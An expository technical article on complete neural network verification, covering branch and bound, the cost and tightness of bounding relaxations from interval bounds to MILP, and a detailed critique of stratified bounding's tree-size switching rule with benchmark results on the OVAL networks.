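# Cheap bounds first, tight bounds for hard subproblems in neural network verification

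## Branch and bound, and the range of bounds it can use

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in a given region. The usual example is an image classifier. Given a picture that the network labels correctly, the task is to prove that the label stays the same when every pixel can change by up to a small amount ε. Testing cannot prove this because the region contains far more inputs than anyone can try, and an attack that finds no misclassified input may have missed one. Engineers who use neural networks to control physical systems face the same kind of question, such as whether a learned controller keeps a system stable from every starting state in some range.

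Verifiers bring these questions into one form. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, attach the property to the network as extra layers, so that the whole computation has a single output f(x) and the property holds if f is positive throughout the input region C. The task is then to prove

min f(x) > 0, over all x in C.

For robustness against one wrong label, f is the network's score for the right label minus its score for the wrong one. If the minimum of f is positive, the property holds by that margin, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

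Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU neurons, which output max(z, 0). A ReLU is linear on either side of zero with a kink at zero, and a network with thousands of kinks can have so many linear pieces that finding the exact minimum is NP-hard. Verifiers therefore use lower bounds, which are numbers provably at or below the minimum. A positive lower bound proves the property, but a negative one is inconclusive because the property may be false or the bound may just be too low. Some lower bounds take little longer to compute than running the network once or twice, while others take thousands of times as long, so much of designing a verifier is deciding where the slower ones are worth computing.

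### Splitting, pruning and counterexamples

For each neuron, the verifier first computes a range [l, u] that contains the neuron's input z for every x in the region. The ReLU copies its input if l ≥ 0 and outputs zero if u ≤ 0. In both cases it is linear over the range and causes no error. The verifier has to approximate only when l < 0 < u, and such a ReLU is called unstable.

Branch and bound removes unstable ReLUs one at a time. The verifier computes a lower bound for the whole region and stops if it is positive. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two subproblems, one with the added constraint z ≥ 0, under which the ReLU outputs its input, and one with z ≤ 0, under which it outputs zero. Each subproblem has at least one fewer unstable ReLU than its parent, so its lower bound is normally higher. The verifier prunes every subproblem whose lower bound is positive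 and splits the others again. The proof is complete when none remain. BaBSR, the variant that Bunel and colleagues built for convolutional networks, always picks the subproblem with the lowest bound next, and it chooses which ReLU to split using a score that estimates how much each split would raise the bound.

Branch and bound can also split the input region itself into smaller boxes. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, do this for control problems, which tend to have few input dimensions. Bunel and colleagues found that input splitting works poorly on image networks, partly because the inputs are a small share of the places where a split is possible.

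Disproving a property requires one input x in the region with f(x) ≤ 0. Verifiers look for such an input throughout the search by evaluating the network at promising points, such as the input that minimizes the approximate problem. According to Li and colleagues' tutorial on α,β-CROWN, that verifier usually runs a gradient-based attack first, then computes bounds once without splitting, and starts branch and bound only if neither step settles the question.

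*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) calls a method sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. Soundness needs only valid lower bounds. Splitting makes the method complete in principle, because a network has finitely many ReLUs. After enough splits, a subproblem has no unstable ReLU left, so f is linear on it and a linear program can find the exact minimum. But n unstable ReLUs can lead to up to 2ⁿ such subproblems. In practice, a verifier runs until a time limit and returns "unknown" if any subproblem is still open.

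Running time is roughly the number of subproblems multiplied by the time spent on each. A tighter bound reduces the number of subproblems but takes longer to compute. Ferrari and colleagues argue that the best balance depends on the network. Fast, loose bounds with many splits work well on smaller networks with few unstable ReLUs, where a single split simplifies the problem a lot. On larger networks, or ones not trained for verification, each split changes little, so this strategy works less well.

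### The bounding methods, in order of cost

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron forward through the network. At a linear layer, the verifier computes the lower bound using the end of each incoming range that makes the output smallest, and the upper bound using the end that makes it largest. At a ReLU, it replaces negative bounds with zero. This takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Interval bounds ignore all dependence between neurons, so two neurons that can never be large at the same time are treated as if they could be. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) compared bounding methods on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. Interval bounds were the fastest but were consistently very loose.

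Linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN and DeepPoly, keeps track of how neurons depend on the input. It encloses the output y of an unstable ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for some slope α between 0 and 1.

The verifier starts with f as a linear function of the last layer's outputs. It replaces each output with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative, so the result never exceeds f. It then substitutes the linear map of the layer before and repeats these steps until only the input x is left. This gives a linear lower bound on f in terms of x, whose minimum over a box takes only simple arithmetic to compute. Li and colleagues say the running time is close to that of an ordinary gradient pass.

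That figure covers one bound on one quantity. The ranges l and u, which fix the lines, also have to be computed, with one bound for each end of each neuron's range. For a medium-sized convolutional network, this takes thousands of bound computations per subproblem. De Palma and colleagues point out that verifiers therefore tend to use the fastest methods for these intermediate ranges and save the slower ones for the final output. Accuracy is limited because linear propagation allows only one line below each ReLU, and plain CROWN picks that line's slope by a fixed rule (1 if u ≥ −l, otherwise 0), regardless of which slope would give the highest final bound.

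The triangle relaxation, also known as the Planet relaxation after the verifier that introduced it, keeps both natural lower lines at once:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe the smallest convex region containing the graph of the ReLU on its range, so no convex relaxation that constrains only z and y, one neuron at a time, can be tighter. With every unstable ReLU relaxed in this way, minimising f becomes a linear program. Dual iterations approach the optimum of that program from below. De Palma and colleagues give neighbouring layers separate copies of the variables they share and attach a multiplier to each requirement that two copies agree. The problem then splits into small subproblems, and for an unstable ReLU the inner minimisation only requires comparing the three corners of the triangle. Any choice of multipliers yields a valid lower bound, so the verifier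 can stop after any iteration and keep the bound it has. Between iterations, it moves the multipliers in a direction that should raise the bound. A single backward pass produces starting multipliers that reproduce the CROWN bound exactly.

Each dual iteration consists of operations much like forward and backward passes, and a GPU can run them for several hundred problems at once. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, which involved no splitting, a few iterations eliminated the loosest of CROWN's bounds, and more iterations improved the average bound considerably. But De Palma and colleagues report that the dual solvers took about three orders of magnitude more time than CROWN.

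An LP solver finds the exact optimum of the same relaxation. Gurobi, the commercial solver in the comparison, gave the best bounds but was extremely slow, although it ran on four CPU cores while the other methods had a GPU. Imposing a time limit on Gurobi made its bounds much worse without noticeably reducing the runtime, because even one iteration of its simplex method takes a lot of computation. The dual solver works towards the same optimum, but unlike the LP solver it gives useful bounds when stopped early.

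Even the exact LP optimum may still be a loose bound. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve these programs to optimality for networks on CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. They measured the largest perturbation that each method could certify as harmless. The LP optimum improved only slightly on a one-pass method by Wong and Kolter, and the smallest perturbations with which an attack succeeded were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified ones. They concluded that relaxing each ReLU separately limits how tight the bounds can be. However, their experiments bounded whole regions without splitting them, and a small improvement in a single bound can help much more in a search tree, where it applies at every node.

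*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves part of the barrier by showing that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any finite ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers. The simplest such network is max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). For a and b in [0, 1], the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, but the true maximum is 1.

Multi-neuron constraints recover some of this loss by relaxing several ReLUs of a layer jointly. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) takes overlapping groups of k neurons, typically three to five. It encloses each group's possible joint inputs in a polytope with 3ᵏ − 1 faces and cuts the polytope along the planes where a neuron's input is zero, so that every ReLU is linear within each piece. It then computes a convex region containing all the pieces, in the space of the group's inputs and outputs,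 and adds the region's faces to the linear program as constraints. A group has up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs (*A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, 2021), and the computation needed for an exact joint hull grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Computing the hull for a whole layer at once is infeasible. PRIMA approximates it even for small groups and does not use dependences between neurons that share no group. Ferrari and colleagues later moved such constraints out of the linear program and into a dual bound that runs on a GPU.

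In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved that even a relaxation that takes the exact joint hull of every layer gives a bound that is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some networks. The set of values that a layer can produce need not be convex, but its hull is, so the hull can contain points that no input reaches. If the later layers have their minimum at such a point, the bound falls below the true minimum. In their small example with two inputs, the true minimum is 1 and the relaxation gives at most 0. The relaxation becomes exact once the verifier partitions the input region into suitable convex pieces, so tight relaxations reduce the need for splitting but don't eliminate it.

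A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) loses nothing. In the encoding that Bunel and colleagues present, each unstable ReLU gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 0 forces y = 0, and δ = 1 forces y = z. If δ may take fractional values, the four constraints reduce to the triangle. A MILP solver therefore starts from the relaxation that the LP solver uses, then does its own branching. It finds the exact minimum, but the time it takes grows exponentially in the worst case. Salman and colleagues note that the time also depends heavily on the training method, since networks trained with a verification-based objective are quick to solve and normally trained ones are much slower.

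### A worked example with two neurons

Take

f(x1, x2) = c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1],

where c is a constant. Call the inputs of the two ReLUs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and their outputs y1 and y2. Both inputs range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. When both are active, their outputs add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2. When only one is active, its output is at most 2. The true minimum of f is therefore c − 2.

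Interval bounds let each output reach 2 independently of the other, which gives c − 4. Linear propagation uses the upper line y ≤ z/2 + 1 for each ReLU. Adding the two lines gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 2 + x1, since x2 cancels, and the bound is c − 3. Both outputs enter f with a minus sign, so only the upper lines affect the bound. The slope α therefore has no effect, dual iterations can't improve the bound, and the triangle LP also gives c − 3.

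The joint hull uses the constraint |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which the separate ranges leave out. This constraint confines (z1, z2) to a diamond, so z1 and z2 cannot both be near 2. On the diamond, y1 + y2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 = 1 + x1, which is 1 lower than the sum of the separate lines. The bound becomes c − 2, the true minimum. PRIMA's enclosing polytope for a pair of neurons would capture this diamond exactly, because its faces limit z1 + z2 and z1 − z2 as well as each input alone.

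| Method | Lower bound | c = 4.5 | c = 3.5 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | c − 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Linear propagation, dual iterations, triangle LP | c − 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Joint hull, MILP | c − 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At c = 4.5, interval bounds are enough, and methods that need more computation are unnecessary. At c = 3.5, the verifier needs linear propagation, but the LP solver would add nothing. At c = 2.5, only the joint hull or the MILP succeeds without splitting. At c = 1.5, the property is false. No lower bound can show this, but evaluating the network at the input (1, 0) does, because it gives f = −0.5.

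*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes another way to reach c − 2. Its relaxation still treats each ReLU alone, but relates the ReLU's output to all the values that feed it, not just to their weighted sum z. Here it gives y1 ≤ 1 + x2 and y2 ≤ 1 − x2, which again add up to y1 + y2 ≤ 2. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such constraints, but in theory the resulting problem can still be solved in polynomial time.

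Linear propagation can also prove the case c = 2.5 if the verifier splits:

- The bound for the whole region is −0.5, so the verifier splits the ReLU with input z1.
- With z1 ≤ 0, y1 is zero and f ≥ c − 1 − z2/2 ≥ c − 2 = 0.5. The verifier prunes this half.
- With z1 ≥ 0, y1 equals x1 + x2 and the bound is c − 3 = −0.5 again. The verifier splits the ReLU with input z2.
- With z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, f = c − x1 − x2, and the bound is 0.5.
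- With z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0, f = c − 2·x1, and the bound is 0.5.

That makes five bound computations, compared with one for the joint hull, so the hull is better here if it takes less time than five backward passes. Interval bounds would fail even after every ReLU is split. When both neurons are active, interval bounds still let y1 and y2 reach 2 at the same time, which gives a lower bound of −1.5 with no unstable ReLU left to split. The completeness of branch and bound depends on a bounding method that is exact on the final subproblems, and interval bounds are not exact there.

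### Different fixed bounds in the same search

The example cannot show how these computation times add up over a real search tree. De Palma and colleagues tested this by keeping BaBSR's branching rule and changing only how it computes the lower bound of each subproblem.

They ran it on the OVAL test set, which has three convolutional ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, all trained to withstand perturbations. Base and Wide both have two convolutional layers and a hidden linear layer, but Base has 3,172 ReLUs and Wide has 6,244. Deep has four convolutional layers and 6,756 ReLUs. The test set includes 100 properties for each network. Verifying a property means showing that no perturbation up to a given radius can push an image into one particular wrong class. Each property had a time limit of one hour, and timeouts counted as a full hour in the average.

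In the table below, "one pass" means the better of two linear propagation bounds, CROWN and the method of Wong and Kolter. Proximal is a dual solver, run for 100 iterations on every subproblem. Each cell gives the share of properties that timed out, the mean time and the mean number of subproblems.

| Bound | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (GPU) | 66%; 2,418 s; 725,628 | 84%; 3,043 s; 736,415 | 53%; 2,055 s; 382,353 |
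| Proximal (GPU) | 20%; 809 s; 166,478 | 10%; 499 s; 80,704 | 3%; 207 s; 18,140 |
| Gurobi LP (CPU) | 25%; 1,352 s; 7,014 | 17%; 1,237 s; 2,737 | 7%; 783 s; 848 |

Proximal, which takes a moderate amount of compute, had the fewest timeouts on all three networks. One-pass bounds, which take the least, had by far the most. The comparison between the two is fair because they ran on the same GPU with the same number of subproblems in parallel (300 on Base, 200 on the others). Two other dual solvers had timeout rates within three percentage points of Proximal's on every network. The advantage evidently comes from iterating on the triangle relaxation, and the choice of solver matters less.

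Dividing the mean subproblem counts by the mean times gives a rough speed for each search. On Base, the one-pass search processed about 300 subproblems per second and Proximal about 206, a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio was also about 1.5 on Wide and about 2 on Deep. These differences are far smaller than the thousandfold difference in the time needed to compute an isolated bound. A likely reason is that BaBSR recomputes the ranges of later neurons after every split, which takes the same time whichever method bounds the output. When a search does a lot of fixed work per subproblem, using a faster but looser final bound gains little speed and gives up a lot of pruning.

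De Palma and colleagues suggest that one-pass bounds fell further behind here than in the tests without splitting because these bounds cannot pass dual information from parent to child. A dual solver starts each child from its parent's final multipliers, so the work done on the parent carries over.

Proximal and Gurobi are harder to compare. Gurobi handled about 5 subproblems per second on Base and about 1 on Deep, yet its timeout rates were only 4 to 7 points above Proximal's, which suggests that its tighter bounds pruned far more. But Gurobi ran on six CPU cores and Proximal on a GPU, so the results reflect differences in hardware as well as in algorithms. The subproblem counts also overstate the difference in tree size. On Base, timeouts account for 720 of Proximal's 809 seconds, so most of the subproblems in its average probably come from unfinished searches, where the count reflects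 speed rather than the size of a completed tree.

The choice of test set also affects the results. Its makers used binary search to choose each property's perturbation radius, so that every problem would reach a certain difficulty for BaBSR with LP bounds. This deliberately excluded properties that any method could prove at once, where a one-pass bound would have looked best.

Every run in this experiment used one method, with a fixed number of iterations, for the entire tree. Proximal presumably ran 100 iterations on many subproblems that a single backward pass could have closed, and the one-pass search kept splitting where a tighter bound would have closed the subproblem. A verifier can avoid both kinds of waste by starting with the faster relaxation and switching a subtree to a tighter one when the expected reduction in subproblems outweighs the extra computation for each bound.

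## Switching a subtree to a tighter relaxation

De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2024) call their method for making this switch stratified bounding in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*. Before bounding a new subproblem, the verifier estimates how many subproblems the loose and the tight method would each need to finish that part of the tree. It switches the subproblem and all its descendants to the tight method if that would reduce the number of subproblems by a larger factor than it increases the time per bound.

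### The solvers

The loose method in their experiments is Big-M, a dual solver for the triangle relaxation. It starts from multipliers that reproduce interval bounds and improves them with gradient-type steps. In tests without splitting, Big-M gave slightly better average bounds than BDD+ in the same time. BDD+ is a proximal solver of the same type as the one in the fixed-bound experiment.

The tight methods work on a relaxation that Ross Anderson and colleagues introduced in 2020. It is equivalent to the one in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. For a ReLU whose inputs x_j have weights w_j and whose bias is b, it has one constraint on the output y for every subset I of the inputs:

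y ≤ Σ (j in I) w_j·(x_j − L_j·(1 − δ)) + Σ (j not in I) w_j·U_j·δ + b·δ.

Here δ is the 0-or-1 variable of the MILP encoding, relaxed to any value between 0 and 1. L_j is the end of x_j's range that makes w_j·x_j smallest, and U_j is the end that makes it largest. In the two-neuron example, where y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), choosing I = {x2} gives y1 ≤ x2 + (1 − δ) + δ = 1 + x2, which is one of the two constraints that made the bound exact.

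There are too many subsets I to list every constraint, but a solver can quickly find the constraint that a given point violates most. Each input contributes one of two terms to the right-hand side, depending on whether it belongs to I, and the solver picks the smaller term for each input separately.

Active Set, the first of the two tight solvers, starts from Big-M's multipliers. It periodically adds multipliers for the most violated constraints, then continues taking gradient steps on the larger set. In the tests without splitting, it added two constraints per neuron every 450 iterations, up to a total of seven. The choice of constraints matters a lot. When De Palma and colleagues added random ones instead, the bounds were only slightly better than those of the triangle relaxation.

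Active Set needs more memory with every constraint it adds. Saddle Point avoids this by storing only certain sums over the multipliers, so its memory use stays fixed however many constraints it draws on. But it caps the size of the multipliers, which can rule out the best ones. Each iteration of either solver takes longer than one of Big-M's because it has to mask the network's weights differently for each constraint. The code is public in *oval bab*, a PyTorch branch-and-bound verifier from the OVAL research group.

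Even a short run on the tighter relaxation improves the bounds. On a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, switching to Active Set after 500 Big-M iterations gave much better bounds than continuing with Big-M for the same time. Running 600 Active Set iterations gave a better average bound than Gurobi with one extra constraint per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. Inside a search, such an improvement is worth the time only if it saves enough subproblems.

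### The tree-size test

The test needs four quantities. The gap g is the distance from the parent's lower bound up to zero, so a parent with bound −1 has g = 1. The branching gain i is the average rise in the lower bound from parent to child. Δ is how much the tight method adds to the loose bound, and the cost ratio c is the time of a tight bound divided by the time of a loose one. The procedure is as follows:

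1. At the root, compute both bounds and set Δ to the tight one minus the loose one.
2. During the search, update i as an exponential moving average, which gives recent splits more weight.
3. For each new subproblem, estimate the size of its subtree under each method:

   N_loose = 2^(g/i + 1) − 1

   N_tight = 2^((g − Δ)/i + 1) − 1

4. If N_loose / N_tight > c, use the tight method for the subproblem and everything below it.

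The formulas come from counting the nodes of a complete binary tree, which has 2^(d + 1) − 1 nodes at depth d. If every split raises the bound by i, each branch needs g/i splits to reach zero. The tight method starts Δ closer to zero, so its tree is Δ/i levels shallower. The gap g has to come from the parent because the test is used to choose which method will compute the subproblem's bound. Using the parent's gap makes both trees about one level too deep, but the ratio of their sizes hardly changes.

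Suppose that the parent's bound is −1, the tight method adds 0.3 and the cost ratio is 4.

| Branching gain i | N_loose | N_tight | Ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,047 | 255 | 8.0 | switch |
| 0.25 | 31 | about 13 | 2.4 | keep the loose method |

With i = 0.1, the tight tree takes as much time as 1,020 loose bounds, about half what the loose tree needs. With i = 0.25, it takes as much time as 52 loose bounds, while the loose tree needs only 31.

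For large trees, the −1 in each formula is negligible and the ratio is close to 2^(Δ/i). The verifier then switches when 2^(Δ/i) > c, which is the same as

i < Δ / log2(c).

Δ/i is the number of levels of splitting that the tight method saves, and each level saved halves the tree. A tight bound that takes four times as long therefore has to save two levels, and one that takes eight times as long has to save three. In the example, the break-even gain is 0.3/2 = 0.15. (The exact ratio is always a little higher than 2^(Δ/i), so the exact test switches slightly sooner. With a gap of 1, it breaks even just above 0.15.)

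Switching is worthwhile when splitting makes slow progress compared with what the tighter relaxation would add. The gap g does not appear in this break-even condition. A subproblem far from zero has a larger tree under both methods, but the tight method shrinks the tree by the same factor whatever the gap.

### Fixed thresholds in the earlier version

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of this work, used four hand-set thresholds to decide when to switch. A subproblem and its descendants got the tight method if its lower bound was close to zero (threshold 0.5), its depth in the tree was at least 0, and the average branching gain was below 0.1. The search also had to have 200 open subproblems before any of them could switch.

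Two of these conditions did little or nothing. The depth condition always held, because every subproblem has a depth of at least 0. De Palma and colleagues give the condition on the lower bound as "at most 0.5", which holds for every open subproblem, since none has a positive bound. They presumably meant a bound of at least −0.5. They report that the threshold on the branching gain had the largest effect on performance, which fits the break-even condition, where i is the only quantity that changes during the search.

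Under that condition, a fixed threshold of 0.1 is right only when Δ/log2(c) equals 0.1. If the tight method takes four times as much compute (c = 4), it must add exactly 0.2 to the bound for this to hold. If it adds 0.6 on some other property, the verifier should switch as soon as the gain falls below 0.3, so the fixed rule switches too late. The fixed threshold also depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying all outputs by ten doesn't change which properties hold, but it makes every branching gain ten times larger, so the fixed rule would switch much less often. The tree-size test uses only ratios of bounds, so its decisions stay the same.

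The two schemes also treat subproblems with bounds far from zero differently. The older rule was justified on the grounds that a tight bound is worth computing only if it is likely to prune the subproblem. The tree-size test also includes savings further down the tree, since a bound too low to prune a subproblem can still reduce the levels of splitting below it. Including these savings makes more sense if the search will finish, but near the time limit a smaller tree helps only if the verifier can complete it.

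The 200-subproblem condition kept easy properties from reaching the slow method. The newer scheme has no such delay and computes one tight bound at the root of every problem to measure Δ.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

The two children of a split usually gain different amounts, so real search trees are not complete. In the two-neuron example with c = 2.5, the first split raised one child's bound from −0.5 to 0.5 and left the other at −0.5. The formula predicts 3 nodes for the average gain of 0.5, but the actual tree had 5.

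The error in the ratio is smaller than the error in the sizes. Suppose every split raises one child's bound by 0.1 and the other's by 0.4. The average is 0.25, so the formula again gives 31 nodes for a gap of 1 and about 13 after a tight bound adds 0.3. Counting the nodes directly gives 71 and 27. Both estimates are less than half the true size, but the estimated ratio is 2.4 and the true ratio is 2.6. In large trees, unequal gains always make the true ratio higher than the average predicts, so the verifier switches too late.

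The branching gain may also shrink with depth, because BaBSR makes the most promising splits first. The moving average would then be too high, and the formula would underestimate the size of the remaining tree. The verifier partly corrects for this by repeating the test at each new subproblem that still uses the loose method, but it cannot undo a switch made too early because a subtree never returns to the loose method.

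Measuring Δ only at the root is a stronger assumption. In the two-neuron example, the tight relaxation adds 1 to the bound at the root. After the split on z1, it still adds 1 in the half with z1 ≥ 0, but it adds nothing in the half with z1 ≤ 0, where linear propagation already gives the true minimum. In general, both relaxations are exact once no unstable ReLU remains, so Δ must have fallen to zero by then. The tight bound also has less room to improve over the same splits, which suggests that its branching gain is smaller than the i measured with the loose method. Ignoring these two effects makes the tight method look better than it is.

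The iteration limit can have the opposite effect, making the Δ from the root too low. A solver that stops after 100 iterations at the root has not reached the optimum of its relaxation. Because each child starts from its parent's multipliers, the tight bound can keep improving down the tree. De Palma and colleagues do not report how Δ varies with depth, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

The formula itself overstates the ratio when the gap g is below Δ, because it gives N_tight < 1 even though the tight method should need one node to prune the subproblem. In the earlier case with i = 0.25, Δ = 0.3 and c = 4, the verifier correctly keeps the loose method at a gap of 1. But once the parent's bound has risen to −0.25, N_loose is 3, N_tight is 0.74 and the ratio is 4.05, so the verifier switches. Sixteen of the loose tree's 31 nodes are leaves whose parents have this bound. The verifier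 would run the tight method on all 16, although the loose one would have closed them, and the whole tree would take as much time as 79 loose bounds instead of 31.

If g falls below Δ − i, N_tight becomes negative, so the ratio is also negative and cannot exceed c. For example, with i = 0.1 and a gap of 0.18, the loose tree has about 6 nodes and a single tight bound takes as long as 4 loose ones. Switching would save time, but the ratio is −46, so the verifier stays with the loose method. This can happen when a problem starts close to zero or when the branching gain has recently dropped.

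Requiring N_tight to be at least 1 fixes both errors. For small gaps, the test then checks whether the loose tree has more than c nodes, which is the right comparison. The published formula has no such minimum, so an implementation based on the paper needs to add one.

Finally, the test assumes that running time is proportional to the number of nodes, but on a GPU, a batch with few subproblems may take nearly as long as a full one. In the extreme case where every batch takes the same time, the running time for a small tree depends more on its number of levels than on its number of nodes. With i = 0.1, the loose tree of 2,047 nodes needs 15 batches of up to 300 if the verifier works level by level. The tight tree of 255 nodes still needs 8 batches, and at a cost ratio of 4 these take as long as 32 loose ones. The test favors switching, but switching would more than double the running time.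 Actual batches lie somewhere between this case and strict proportionality, so the node count is a good guide only when the tree is many times larger than a batch.

### Results with 100 Active Set iterations

De Palma and colleagues tested stratified bounding inside BaBSR on the OVAL properties, with the same time limit as in the fixed-bound experiment. Big-M ran for 180 iterations per subproblem and Active Set for 100. The cells again give timeouts, mean time and mean number of subproblems.

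| Bound | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M alone | 19%; 827 s; 68,582 | 12%; 534 s; 35,877 | 4%; 253 s; 9,347 |
| Active Set alone | 7%; 422 s; 9,472 | 3%; 170 s; 1,873 | 2%; 227 s; 2,302 |
| Big-M, then Active Set | 7%; 415 s; 10,449 | 3%; 163 s; 2,402 | 2%; 200 s; 2,710 |
| Gurobi, triangle LP, then one extra constraint per neuron | 15%; 949 s; 1,572 | 6%; 762 s; 514 | 2%; 800 s; 392 |

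On Base and Wide, nearly all of the improvement over Big-M comes from the tighter relaxation. Using Active Set everywhere cuts the mean time by 404 s on Base and 364 s on Wide, and starting with Big-M and then switching to Active Set saves only another 7 s on each. On Deep, the tighter relaxation saves 26 s and switching saves another 28 s.

The break-even rule helps to explain the difference. Judging from mean times and mean subproblem counts, Active Set took roughly 3.7 times as long per subproblem as Big-M on Base, 6.1 times as long on Wide and 3.6 times as long on Deep. It reduced the mean number of subproblems by factors of 7.2, 19 and 4.1. On Base and Wide, the reduction far outweighed the extra time per subproblem, so using the tight method everywhere was already a good policy. On Deep, the two factors were nearly equal, which probably means that Active Set was worthwhile on some properties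 and not on others. A rule for choosing between the methods would help most in that case. These averages include unfinished searches, so the factors are only approximate.

If each solver took its usual average time per subproblem, the same figures imply that the stratified search used Active Set on roughly 85% of subproblems on Base, 70% on Wide and 65% on Deep. The search therefore spent most of its time in the tight method, partly because the test set leaves out the easiest properties. Starting with Big-M would probably save more time on a test set that included them.

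Timeouts strongly affect these means, since each one adds 36 s to an average over 100 properties. On Base, Active Set had 12 fewer timeouts than Big-M, which removes 432 s from the mean. The mean falls by only 404 s because the newly solved properties still take some time. On Wide, 9 fewer timeouts account for 324 of the 364 s difference. The means count each unsolved property as one hour, although it would have taken longer, so they understate the tighter relaxation's advantage on hard properties.

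Active Set had the same number of timeouts with and without switching, so this comparison is cleaner. Excluding timeouts, switching cuts the mean time per solved property from 183 to 175 s on Base (4%), from 64 to 57 s on Wide (11%) and from 158 to 130 s on Deep (18%). But a single additional timeout would have outweighed the saving on Base or Wide several times over, so the results are only weak evidence that switching helps on those two networks.

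The search in the Gurobi row used by far the fewest subproblems and timed out less often than Big-M, but it was slower on Wide and Deep as well as Base because its tight bounds took too long to compute. Part of the difference again comes from hardware, since Gurobi ran on a CPU. Giving Gurobi the exact MILP, with constraints from the tight relaxation added as cuts, worked much worse and timed out on 82%, 64% and 91% of properties. De Palma and colleagues attribute the difference between the two Gurobi methods to BaBSR's branching, which is designed for neural networks.

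The tree-size test did not clearly beat the older hand-set thresholds when the tight method was Active Set. Mean times with the thresholds were 403 s on Base, 180 s on Wide and 198 s on Deep, against 415, 163 and 200 s with the tree-size test. Timeouts were the same. The two papers report identical results for Big-M and Active Set alone, so the switching rule appears to be the only change. The improvement on Wide matters a little because the thresholds were slower there than using Active Set from the start.

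The change made more difference for the two Gurobi methods. The mean time fell from 1,191 to 949 s on Base and from 1,273 to 762 s on Wide, but rose from 705 to 800 s on Deep. The older rule's 200-subproblem threshold may explain much of the improvement. Reaching 200 open subproblems takes at least 199 splits, or about 400 bound computations. In the fixed-bound experiment, Gurobi solved about two subproblems per second on Wide, so the older rule would have delayed the switch by about three minutes on every property. Big-M on a GPU reaches the same threshold in seconds.

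De Palma and colleagues also compared their verifier with two others. ERAN, a verification toolbox from ETH Zurich, timed out on 5% of properties on Base, 9% on Wide and 0% on Deep, so it solved two more than Active Set on Base and Deep and six fewer on Wide. ERAN's results came from a competition and were run on different hardware, and BaBSR with any of the dual solvers was faster on most properties. Fast-and-Complete, which combines fast dual bounds with Gurobi, averaged 57 s on Deep with 1% timeouts, less than a third of the stratified search's time, but it timed out on 16% of properties on Base and 8% on Wide. De Palma and colleagues expect that a verifier could combine the strengths of both methods by replacing Big-M with Fast-and-Complete's bounds and switching to Active Set on the harder subtrees. They did not test this, but the results on Deep suggest that a better loose method could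 save more time than a better switching rule.

### Longer runs of the tight solvers

A further experiment kept Big-M as the loose method and gave the tight one more iterations. The cells have the same format as before.

| Tight method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Set, 100 iterations | 7%; 415 s; 10,449 | 3%; 163 s; 2,402 | 2%; 200 s; 2,710 |
| Active Set, 600 iterations | 6%; 360 s; 4,806 | 3%; 181 s; 1,404 | 1%; 148 s; 1,062 |
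| Active Set, 1,650 iterations | 6%; 463 s; 7,485 | 3%; 286 s; 1,635 | 1%; 251 s; 1,119 |
| Saddle Point, 1,000 iterations | 7%; 382 s; 5,673 | 7%; 417 s; 1,901 | 7%; 541 s; 2,552 |
| Saddle Point, 4,000 iterations | 7%; 435 s; 4,860 | 3%; 403 s; 1,703 | 4%; 483 s; 1,444 |

Raising Active Set from 100 to 600 iterations reduced the mean time by 55 s on Base and 52 s on Deep. On both networks, one fewer property timed out. That accounts for at most 36 s of the reduction, so the remaining properties also took less time in total. On Wide, the number of subproblems fell by about 40%, but the search became 18 s slower. De Palma and colleagues found that the longer runs sped up the harder properties and slowed down the easier ones, and that on Wide they did not prune enough subproblems to make up for the time they took.

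Active Set was slower with 1,650 iterations than with 600 on all three networks and solved no additional properties. The increase was between 102 and 105 s per property on every network. This suggests that the extra time comes from a fixed amount of work that every property requires, such as the tight bound at the root or a few slow batches. If the extra iterations slowed every subproblem, the increase should be larger on networks with larger trees.

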